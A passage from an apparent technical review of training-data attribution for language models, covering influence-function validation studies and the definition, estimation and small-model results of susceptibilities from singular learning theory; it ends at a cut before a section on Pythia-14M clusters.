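The first studies at scale had no known correct answers to check their results against. Grosse and colleagues read the top-ranked sequences and found that they were related to the query in more abstract ways in larger models, although much of the signal still came from surface features of the text.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked which documents contribute to mathematical reasoning. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Each reasoning question involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations.

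The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for that question 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answer to a reasoning question almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the models' answers to one reasoning question tended to influence their answers to others of the same type, and many demonstrated a method, such as calculating a slope in code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from such documents. They also found that code was far more common near the top of the rankings for reasoning than in the training data as a whole.

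Ruis and colleagues checked their influence scores by retraining, but only in fine-tuning. Removing the documents with the highest influence lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random documents did. They could not repeat this for pretraining, so the only evidence for the code finding is the scores themselves.

The figures for facts could have two explanations. The scores may miss the documents that taught the model the fact, or the model may have learned the fact from text that never states it outright. Chang and co-workers' 2025 results with TrackStar, an influence method designed for pretraining data, are ambiguous in the same way. TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at retrieving text that states a given fact. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that controls what the model learns from.

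### A test with a known answer

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Under the Influence*. They picked a property of text, such as a grammatical construction, and removed from the corpus every sentence in which their filter detected it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. If only the model trained on the full corpus prefers a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, the preference presumably came from the removed sentences. A good influence score for that preference should rank those sentences near the top.

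The models use the GPT-2 design and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The four grammatical properties depend on a small set of words or on a rare type of sentence. Negative polarity items, for instance, are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or similar trigger. For facts, the researchers removed sentences that mention both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mention only one of them if that entity is fairly rare. They trained an additional model on Wikipedia because their main corpus supports few of the facts in the benchmark.

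The table shows the results for the largest grammar model and the two fact models. "Lost" counts the items that only the full model got right, and "gained" counts those that only the filtered model got right.

| Property | Correct / incorrect example | Full corpus | Filtered corpus | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
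| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, main corpus | Warsaw as the capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

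Guessing would score 50% on the grammatical pairs and close to zero on the facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used the "lost" items as queries and scored 5 million sampled sentences for each property. Their main score is a sentence's influence on the correct member of a pair minus its influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two members share and leaves mostly the property itself.

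They compared three ways of handling curvature. GradSim ignores it and measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of the training text and the queries, and gives less weight to directions that nearly all the queries share. K-FAC is the factorised approximation behind EK-FAC, the method Chen and colleagues used. On a smaller sample, EK-FAC's extra correction raised average precision by less than half a percentage point.

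The next table gives precision in the top ten, which is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property.

| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best precision was 35% on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best there, with K-FAC close behind. K-FAC was therefore the most consistent of the three. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, although TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on wh-islands.

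These numbers are far better than chance for facts, since only a tiny fraction of the sentences mention both entities. They are less impressive compared with BM25, which only matches words. BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision and equalled the best influence method on wh-islands, but did worse on the other properties. It scored perfectly on reflexives because the two members of a pair differ only in the pronoun, so the contrast reduces to a search for "himself", and every sentence with "himself" counts as a hit. For facts, the same contrast reduces to a search for the answer alone, which finds many sentences about Paris that don't mention France.

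A real output usually has no matching incorrect sentence whose influence can be subtracted. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well as subtracting for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but was much less precise for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### What the misses contain

A sentence without the target property may still be relevant. Many of K-FAC's misses for grammar contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links a masculine pronoun to a boy. Sindlinger and colleagues regard most of these sentences as indirect evidence from which the model could have learned. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the sentences.

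The hits often repeated wording from the query. In the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved contained the same pronoun as the query, and 79% of the sentences with negative polarity items contained the same item. For reflexives and wh-islands, precision was only a little higher on pairs that the model had learned from the removed text than on other pairs. A measure of what taught the model should show a larger difference, so the score seems to partly reflect resemblance between texts.

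The misses for facts are more troubling. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two entities and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text.

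Sentences about only one entity may still help a model answer correctly. A model that has read "Paris" very often may choose it as the answer to many questions about France without having learned a relation between the two. The filtering results also suggest that the removed sentences were not the only source of these facts. The full model trained on the main corpus knew 113 of the facts the corpus supports, and the filtered model still got 61 of them right. On Wikipedia, the filtered model got 398 of 659 right. The answer key for facts is therefore incomplete, and low precision against it does not show that the scores failed.

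The answer key is also noisy, because each comparison used one seed and the two models were trained on their data in different orders. The "gained" column gives a rough measure of this noise, since removing evidence should rarely teach a model anything. Some gains are real. With "Warsaw" gone from the corpus, for example, "Prague" has less competition as the capital of the Czech Republic. Still, gains were rare for existential "there" and negative polarity items and common for reflexives and facts, where recovery was poorest. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, 38% of the sentences that the wh-island filter caught were not wh-islands, and it missed 38% of the real ones.

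On balance, the test supports using influence scores to find candidate documents when a property is tied to a distinctive pattern of words. It gives little support for treating the ten highest-scoring documents as the source of a fact. The method may also work better on larger models than this test shows, because Grosse and colleagues found more abstract matches as models grew.

### Why a common genre is not always a needed one

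Suppose that code makes up 10% of a corpus and 30% of the documents most influential for arithmetic. This would not be enough to conclude that the model needs code to do arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues found that code was overrepresented among the most harmful documents as well as the most helpful. A genre whose documents produce large and varied gradients will appear often at both ends of a ranking, even if the effects cancel when added up. Textbooks might also teach the same procedures if the code were removed.

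In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) directly compared rankings with the effects of deleting text. They trained a 152-million-parameter model on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as "412 + 6 = 418", descriptions in words, and traces of code. They tested the model on problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order the training problems never used.

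The MAGIC method differentiates through the actual steps of training, so it doesn't have to assume that the model has reached a minimum of the loss. It failed over the whole training run of a smaller model because the numbers overflowed, and a repaired version predicted the results of retraining barely better than chance. It worked well over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave correlations near zero on the same test.

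In these windows, worked examples and isolated facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5%. Code traces were mildly overrepresented. The researchers then returned to a checkpoint where the skill was just appearing, deleted one family at a time, and trained for eight passes over the remaining data. As a control, they deleted the same number of random blocks.

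| Text deleted | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

Isolated facts were about as concentrated at the top of the ranking as worked examples, but deleting them made the model fail 22 of the 148 problems, while deleting worked examples made it fail all of them. Deleting code traces made it fail nine. The result for worked examples is harder to interpret because they share the test's format, and the model may have lost its ability to handle that format along with the arithmetic.

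The four families ranked in the same order by overrepresentation as by damage, which supports the rankings. Four items fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the match is not due to chance, overrepresentation can be used to choose which genre to test first, but not to predict how much the model would lose.

A ranking can also miss a genre altogether. Lee and colleagues pretrained smaller models on either code or web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model that started on code solved 130 problems, and the one that started on web text solved 26. But within the arithmetic phase, deleting code traces did no more harm than deleting random text. Pretraining on code had made the model learn arithmetic faster, and scores confined to the later phase could not measure that effect.

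Deletion can also understate how useful a ranking is. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* is a study of fine-tuning by a team that includes all three researchers behind Mechanistic Data Attribution. The target behaviour was declining to answer unanswerable questions. The team selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by influence and either deleted them or doubled their weight. In four models the effects were weak and unstable, and some went the wrong way. Rewriting the answers in the same examples moved the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The team had used the scores to find examples whose rewriting could readily change the model, even though the model could do without their original text.

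### What follows for scores aimed at components

No published study appears to have run a test like Sindlinger and colleagues' on component scores. Chen and colleagues showed that their top-ranked samples together affect when a head forms, but they could not measure what share of the responsible text the ranking recovers, because nobody knew beforehand which text was responsible. The closest thing to a check on circuits is a 2025 study by Adam and co-workers, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) summarises. In a small transformer trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic, influence reflected which circuit a sample relied on. This is encouraging, but matching samples to circuits is easier in a model with only two tasks.

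A proper test would be hard to build for induction heads. Sindlinger and colleagues' design works only if a filter can isolate the property and particular examples carry it, but repetition occurs in nearly every genre. A researcher would have to strip repeated sequences from the whole corpus, confirm that the heads no longer form, and then restore the repetition in a known set of documents. The influence scores would pass if those documents ranked highest.

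Until then, the output tests are the best guide, and they suggest that accuracy will vary by component. Induction heads respond to a pattern that is visible in the text, as existential "there" is, so their scores may be among the more trustworthy. Components that store facts are likely to be harder to trace. A contrast is useful here too. Chen and colleagues' probe scores a head on copying but doesn't correct for text that strengthens the head's output in general. Subtracting the same measurement taken on blocks that don't repeat might make the ranking more specific to copying.

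Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser. The rankings of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated across runs (at most 0.09), but the overrepresentation of whole families recurred. A list of the documents that most influenced one head may therefore describe only a single training run, while a total by genre is more likely to hold for another, so the table's rows should be genres. Each total should include both the harmful and helpful ends of the ranking, and showing that a genre is necessary still requires a training run without it.

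## How susceptibilities are defined and estimated

A susceptibility measures how a component's expected contribution to the loss would change if the training data shifted slightly towards one genre. Unlike Mechanistic Data Attribution, this method does not require a probe written for a component whose function is already known. The same calculation works for every component, so in principle it can fill in the whole table. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and the primer *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains the mathematics.

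### Learning structure from a small push

Physicists who cannot look inside a material often push it slightly and measure how it responds. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with the Ising model, a simulated magnet made of a grid of spins. Each spin points up or down, neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat flips them at random.

The researchers removed all but one site from the middle column of a 20-by-20 grid of spins, leaving a wall with a small gap. If a weak magnetic field favoured "up" at a single spin on the left, the left half's total magnetisation would respond up to about 25 times as strongly as the right half's at moderate temperatures. Someone who knew only these two responses could infer that a barrier separates the halves.

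One can find this out without applying the field, by recording whether the chosen spin and each half of the undisturbed magnet tend to fluctuate together. Their covariance, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, measures this tendency. In a second simulation, with three regions and two chosen spins in each, the covariance between a spin and its own region was about 25 to 41, while the covariance between two regions on opposite sides of a wall was at most about 1.

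In the first simulation, the responses don't reveal the wall near the temperature at which the whole magnet aligns, because fluctuations spread through the gap and both halves respond about equally. The method for language models has a counterpart to temperature whose value the researcher has to choose, and a poor choice could hide structure in the same way.

| Magnet | Language model |
|---|---|
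| Arrangement of spins | Setting of the weights |
| Energy | Loss |
| Field applied to one spin | Slightly more text of one genre, or more of one token in context |
| Magnetisation of a region | Rise in loss when one component's weights vary |

### The definition

Let w* be the trained weights and L(w) the average loss on the training distribution q. The local posterior is a probability distribution over weights that favours low loss and closeness to w*:

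p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

nβ corresponds to inverse temperature. At nβ = 30, raising the loss by 0.1 makes a setting of the weights about 20 times less likely. γ sets the penalty for moving away from w*. The term "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where a posterior combines the evidence from n examples with a prior belief. Here the prior is a preference for weights near w*.

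Now split the weights into v, which belong to the component, and u, which are all the others. An observable is any number that depends on the weights. For a component, Baker and colleagues use

φ(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

The expression in square brackets is the rise in the whole model's loss above its trained value. The delta function δ excludes every setting in which a weight outside the component differs from its trained value. Averaging φ therefore measures how much the loss rises when only the component's weights vary.

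The push is a small change in the data. Take a probe distribution q′, such as the court opinions in FreeLaw, and mix a fraction h of it into the training distribution:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

If L′ is the average loss on the probe text, the loss on the mixture is L + h ΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ under the local posterior for this mixture. The susceptibility is the rate at which that average changes as the first bit of probe text enters, divided by nβ:

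χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0

### Why no retraining is needed

The derivative seems to require a new posterior for each mixture, but a short calculation avoids this. Write the average as a ratio, with π(w) standing for the distance penalty:

⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h)

N(h) = ∫ φ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw

Differentiating either integral with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL. At h = 0, this gives N′/Z = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. By the quotient rule,

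d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Every average on the right-hand side uses the original training mixture, so a researcher can sample weights around the trained model, measure the loss on each genre at each sample, and calculate all the responses without retraining. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives this identity's precise name as the static fluctuation–response relation and notes that people often loosely call it the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

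### From tokens to genres

The probe can be a single token y in a context x. The token's susceptibility is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that token. Since ΔL is the average of ℓ − L over a genre's tokens and covariance is linear, the genre's susceptibility is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities.

Baker and colleagues checked this in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. Across heads and datasets, the per-token averages correlated at 0.958 with susceptibilities estimated directly for whole datasets. The direct estimates used mixtures with 10% probe text, so the per-token averages should be ten times as large, and the fitted slope was 9.8. They kept the share of probe text small because the trained weights may be far from a minimum of the loss on very different text.

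A head can respond strongly to many tokens in a genre and still have a genre value near zero, because positive and negative values cancel in the average. For one head and about 163,000 tokens of code, the positive values added up to 139,458 and the negative ones to −205,255, for an average of only −0.40.

The difference ℓ − L averages to zero over the whole training distribution, so each component's susceptibilities to all the genres, weighted by the genres' shares of the corpus, add up to zero. Each entry in the table is therefore relative to the corpus as a whole. A genre that resembles the overall mixture will have an entry near zero even if the component depends on patterns in that genre.

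The sizes of susceptibilities are also hard to compare between genres. Baker and colleagues warn that a probe distribution far from the training data can produce larger values because shifting towards it changes the data more. Comparing how different components respond to the same genre is more informative. Researchers collect the values in a response matrix and analyse it to find groups of related components. *Patterning* (2026) proposes inverting the matrix to choose training data.

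### Expression and suppression

Suppose a sampler has produced three settings of a component's weights. For each setting, the researcher records how far the model's overall loss is above its trained value and how far the loss on one token is above the average loss on all text.

| Sampled setting | Component loss | Token's excess loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
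| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2 | 0.3 | 0.733 |

The covariance is 0.733 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.133, so the susceptibility is about −0.13. Changes to the component that damage the model overall also make this token harder to predict, as we would expect if the component helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression".

If the token's losses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the average product is 0.467 and the susceptibility is about +0.13. Here, the changes that damage the model make the token easier to predict. The undamaged component presumably lowers the token's probability, directly or by raising the probability of another continuation. Baker and colleagues call this suppression.

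The sign depends on the context as well as the token. In text from research papers, one head has positive values for "to" as an English word and negative values for "to" inside LaTeX commands. The researchers subtract each component's average across tokens before interpreting the signs, so "expression" means the component supports a continuation more than it supports a typical one.

Ablation provides an independent check on this interpretation, because switching off a head that supports a token should raise the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation for two heads on code and mathematics problems, and found almost no correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. However, the result also means that ablation does not confirm the labels, and a negative susceptibility alone is weak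 evidence that a head directly raises a token's probability.

### Sampling by noisy training

Nobody can calculate averages over millions of weights exactly, so researchers estimate them from samples. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. It starts at the trained weights and repeats the step

v ← v − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_batch(v) + γ(v − v*)] + noise

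The gradient term lowers the loss on a random batch of text, the γ term pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and the noise, which has variance ε for each weight, keeps them moving. Baker and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Step size ε | 0.001 |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 30 |
| Pull γ | 300 |
| Independent chains | 4 |
| Samples per chain | 200 for genres, 100 for tokens |
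| Sequences per batch | 64 for genres, 16 for tokens |

With these values, each step moves every weight 15% of the way back to its trained value and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A weight that has no effect on the loss would typically end up about 0.06 from where it started.

Each setting is a small change from the previous one, so successive samples are correlated. If every step counts as a sample, 200 samples contain as much information about the average position of such a weight as about 16 independent ones. Baker and colleagues average over several chains, which they say only partly solves the problem. They consider the quality of the sampling the method's main limitation and say the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

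*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports serious problems with SGLD sampling in a larger model, Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and not the loss. In 90.5% of about 20,700 tests that varied one head or MLP layer, the loss was still rising across the retained samples, so the chains had not settled.

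In those tests, γ was below 0.03, compared with 300 for Baker and colleagues, so the results may not apply to the smaller model, but they show that the settings need checking for each model. Averaging over all the steps ranked the components almost identically to averaging over only the last 60 (a correlation of 0.994), although the estimates themselves often differed by a factor of nearly two. Rankings of components may therefore be more reliable than the sizes of the estimates.

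### A separate chain for every component

The component observable freezes all the other weights, so each component needs its own chain. The estimate also needs the token's average excess loss when every weight can vary, because the shift in data changes the posterior for the whole network. One additional chain, with no weights frozen, provides that average for all the components.

This second chain makes the sign harder to interpret, because the sign depends partly on how changes elsewhere in the network affect the token. The worked example used an average of 0.3 from the component's own samples. If the unrestricted samples gave 0.4 instead, the estimate would be −0.733 + 2 × 0.4, or about +0.07, and the apparent expression would become suppression even though the component's samples were the same.

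The estimate also leaves out a scaling factor that differs between components and is hard to compute. As Elliott and Murfet explain, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) subtracts each component's mean across tokens and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the factor. It then subtracts each token's average across components, which removes any offset the components share. The resulting values show which tokens a component responds to relatively strongly, but not how strongly it responds overall.

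Baker and colleagues estimate the cost at one checkpoint as

components × samples × (one training step + genres × one forward pass)

with roughly 100 samples per component. Another genre adds only forward passes, which run the model without updating it, while another component requires a new chain. New rows of the table are therefore cheap and new columns expensive. Covering all 384 attention heads at a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. The researchers see no practical obstacle to reaching 10 billion parameters, though they expect the results to be harder to interpret in larger models.

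### The local learning coefficient

The choice of φ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. Researchers estimate it as

λ̂ = nβ (⟨L⟩ − L(w*))

For a single weight with curvature a, the loss rises by a/2 times the squared distance from the minimum. Without the pull γ, that squared distance averages 1/(nβa) under the local posterior, so the expected rise is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ is one half. The curvature cancels out, so each constrained direction counts as one half however steep it is. A direction that does not affect the loss counts as zero. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss,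 so the two weights together have a coefficient of one half instead of one.

The pull reduces each direction's contribution to the count. A direction with curvature a contributes half of a/(a + γ/nβ), and γ/nβ is 10 in the settings of Baker and colleagues. A direction with curvature 10 therefore contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 1 contributes about 0.05, so the estimate leaves out most of the constraint from gently curved directions.

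A component's coefficient is nβ times the average excess loss when only that component's weights vary. Up to constant factors, the component's susceptibility is therefore approximately the rate at which this coefficient changes as the data shift. It is only approximate because φ uses the original loss, while a coefficient for the shifted data would use the shifted loss. In the simplest case, with one weight, Elliott and Murfet's formulas imply that the susceptibility is negative when more of a token in the data would constrain the weight more tightly.

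If the coefficient reflects a component's role, removing components with higher values should have a larger effect. Ji and colleagues tested this on strings of nested brackets, using a sampler that limited how far the weights could move. Across 144 components of Pythia-1B, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of switching each component off. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The link between coefficient and role is therefore much less well supported for ordinary writing, which makes up most of the genres in the table.

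### Influence functions as a special case

The covariance formula works for any observable. If φ is the loss on a test example and the push is extra weight on a training example, the susceptibility becomes

χ = −Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_train)

This is the Bayesian influence function, up to a constant factor. It is negative when the settings that raise the loss on the training example also tend to raise it on the test example, so giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the test example.

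Elliott and Murfet show that, for a loss with a single, well-behaved minimum, the result is approximately the classical influence divided by nβ. Using the covariance avoids inverting the curvature matrix, which has no inverse when the loss is flat in some directions. The difficulty is then in drawing good samples rather than approximating curvature.

Choosing the strength of the pull also amounts to choosing a damping, because in a quadratic loss the pull adds γ/nβ to every curvature. The settings of Baker and colleagues correspond to a damping of 10. In the earlier two-weight example, sample A overtook sample B once the damping exceeded 2, so A would rank first with these settings.

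At a minimum of the overall loss, the gradient is zero, so the classical influence of every training example on that loss is also zero. The susceptibility of the component observable can still distinguish one token from another because it depends on how each token affects the curvature of the loss.

### From sampled weights to trained weights

Using susceptibilities to explain training assumes that weights sampled around a finished model respond to a shift in the data much as the model would if it trained on the shifted data. The proof above applies to the posterior and does not cover gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Like the influence formula, the theory assumes that training has reached a minimum, which Elliott and Murfet acknowledge is only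 approximately true.

There is better evidence for a related hypothesis, that the loss near a solution reflects how the solution works internally. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, tested it on 38,019 small automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, then accept or reject it. All gave the same answers on a set of test strings, but some sent accepted and rejected strings through separate sets of intermediate states. The researchers proved that this separation leaves a distinctive pattern in the susceptibilities, and in their estimates the pattern appeared only in automata with the separation. Susceptibilities can therefore reveal differences in computation that the outputs on those strings do not show. The result doesn't settle the question about training, because the automata were not produced by gradient descent.

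A direct test would change the data, continue training and measure the component. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) used a similar design but changed a training setting instead of the data. Truong took checkpoints of a small transformer learning modular addition, tripled the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights) for 200 steps, and compared each run with an otherwise identical one. Repeated runs from the same checkpoint responded consistently, so researchers can measure the response to further training. The same design with a slightly shifted mixture of text would show whether susceptibilities estimated from the posterior predict how a head changes during training.

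Even a successful prediction would describe a component that already exists, so susceptibilities, like influence functions, cannot show whether a head would have formed without code in the training data. Repeating the calculation during training comes closer to explaining how a head forms, because it can reveal which genres the head responds to as it develops. Baker and colleagues did this at 29 checkpoints, starting from the untrained model.

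## What susceptibilities show in small language models

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a language model small enough that researchers had already worked out what many of its heads do. It is the two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters described earlier. Each layer has eight attention heads, and the training text came from the Pile. The heads are numbered by layer and position, starting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer. Hoogland, Wang and co-workers had identified these jobs in earlier studies:

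| Heads | Job |
|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Attending to the previous token |
| 0:5 | Attending to the current token |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction |
| 1:0 to 1:5 | Predicting multigrams, which are common token sequences, sometimes with gaps |
| 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Predicting closing brackets (two of these are also multigram heads) |

The calculation of susceptibilities uses none of this information, so the known jobs are a fair test of the method.

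### Most of the response is common to all heads

The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and calculated every head's susceptibility to every token. This gave a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They rescaled the columns to the same mean and spread, then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately.

Within one layer, each token is a point with eight coordinates, one per head. The analysis finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are called principal components, a term unrelated to the components of a network. Each direction has a loading for every head and a coefficient for every token, so it links a group of heads to a kind of text.

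| Direction | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated pairs |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against various other tokens |

The first row means that the heads respond almost identically. If every pair of heads in a layer were equally correlated, these shares would imply correlations of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. The differences between heads in layer 1 lie in the remaining 0.86% of the variance.

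Baker and colleagues interpret the first direction as word segmentation, the problem of finding where words begin and end, which infants also have to solve. They found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, which is evidence against the alternative that the direction reflects how predictable a token is. This alternative is plausible because the end of a word is usually easier to guess than its beginning.

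Because the first direction dominates, an unadjusted entry for one head in the table of genres and components mostly measures how the whole layer responds to that genre. To learn about the head itself, a researcher has to remove the shared response and work with the small differences that remain.

### The second direction recovers the induction circuit

In the second direction, the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head have positive loadings, and the other eleven heads have negative ones. The tokens with the most negative coefficients tend to complete a repeated pair that is uncommon in general, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". The signs mean that the induction circuit supports these continuations relative to the other heads, which tend to suppress them. Word endings show the reverse pattern, with the other heads supporting them relative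 to the induction circuit, which tends to suppress them.

The best evidence that this is more than coincidence comes from repeating the analysis on three more models, trained from different random seeds. The same jobs fell to different heads each time:

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
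| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues report that in all four runs, the heads with positive loadings in the second direction make up the induction circuit. This direction accounts for little variance, but it is clearly not noise, since it is also stable across ten fresh samples of tokens from the first model.

The third direction is harder to interpret. Its tokens include many closing brackets, and three of the five heads with positive loadings are the bracket heads. Another, 1:4, seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases. The researchers suggest that these phrases, and web addresses, resemble brackets because an opening element needs a later one. That is possible, but they concede that the match is weaker than for induction.

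The claim that the multigram heads suppress repetition has some support. Their susceptibilities rise with context length, as expected if the heads oppose repeated pairs, since a longer context contains more pairs that could recur. But Baker and colleagues found almost no relationship between a head's average susceptibility to a token and the head's direct effect on that token's logit, so the mechanism behind the suppression is unknown.

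### Values by genre and head

Baker and colleagues also plotted a susceptibility for each head on each of 12 Pile sources, and on a separate collection of GitHub code, throughout training. These plots are close to the table of genres and components, although they have no row for fiction because the team's data left out the main book collections. Only a few of the values appear as numbers. The following come from samples of about 163,000 tokens:

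| Text | Head | Sum of positive values | Sum of negative values | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0:0 | 171,561 | −145,342 | +0.16 |
| GitHub code | 0:1 | 139,458 | −205,255 | −0.40 |
| General web pages | 0:0 | 128,026 | −130,095 | −0.01 |

Head 0:1 stands out from the other heads on code but not on court opinions or posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. To find out why, the researchers broke its susceptibility down by token. Spaces made by far the largest negative contribution. The code sample contains about 43,000 spaces, compared with 32,000 for court opinions and 16,000 for Hacker News, and the head's susceptibility to each one averages −1.89. Spaces therefore contribute about −0.50 to the head's average on code, while all the other tokens together contribute about +0.10.

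Head 0:1's value of −0.40 is negative only because of spaces, so that value alone does not show that the head is specialised for programming. Head 0:0 averages −1.49 per space, so spaces account for less than a fifth of the gap between the two heads' totals on code. Most of the gap comes from other tokens, which the researchers did not analyse in the same detail.

On web pages, head 0:0 responds to individual tokens about as strongly as it does in code, but the positive and negative values nearly cancel, so its overall value is close to zero, as are those of the other heads. Such small values are expected for the largest source in the Pile and do not mean that web pages contributed little to the heads.

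Averaging by genre makes the differences between heads easier to see. When Baker and colleagues analysed the values for all genres and checkpoints together, the first direction accounted for 85.78% of the variance and the second for 10.76%. The second again separated the multigram heads from the rest, with its strongest positive loading on head 0:1. Because this analysis combines genres with stages of training, the larger share does not reflect genre alone.

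### A table made from two smaller tables

The result for spaces fits a general formula. Baker and colleagues describe text as a combination of patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a group of contexts with the continuations that tend to follow them. In one example, a full stop can precede either a capitalised word or a new line. One mode represents the average of the two continuations, and another the contrast between them.

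If a genre differs from the corpus only in what follows each context, then for any head

susceptibility to the genre = sum over modes of (the genre's excess of the mode × the head's susceptibility to the mode)

In matrix form this is X = CP, where X holds each genre's value for each head, C lists how much of each mode a genre adds or removes, and P lists how each head responds to each mode. Each value in X is a weighted sum of a head's responses to the modes, so if two genres have the same excess of a mode, that mode contributes equally to their values for a given head. C depends only on the text, so the model affects X only through P.

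Nobody can calculate all the modes of a corpus like the Pile, so C and P are not available separately. But tokens that share a mode should produce similar responses if the model has learned that mode, so researchers can still look for groups of tokens with similar responses.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

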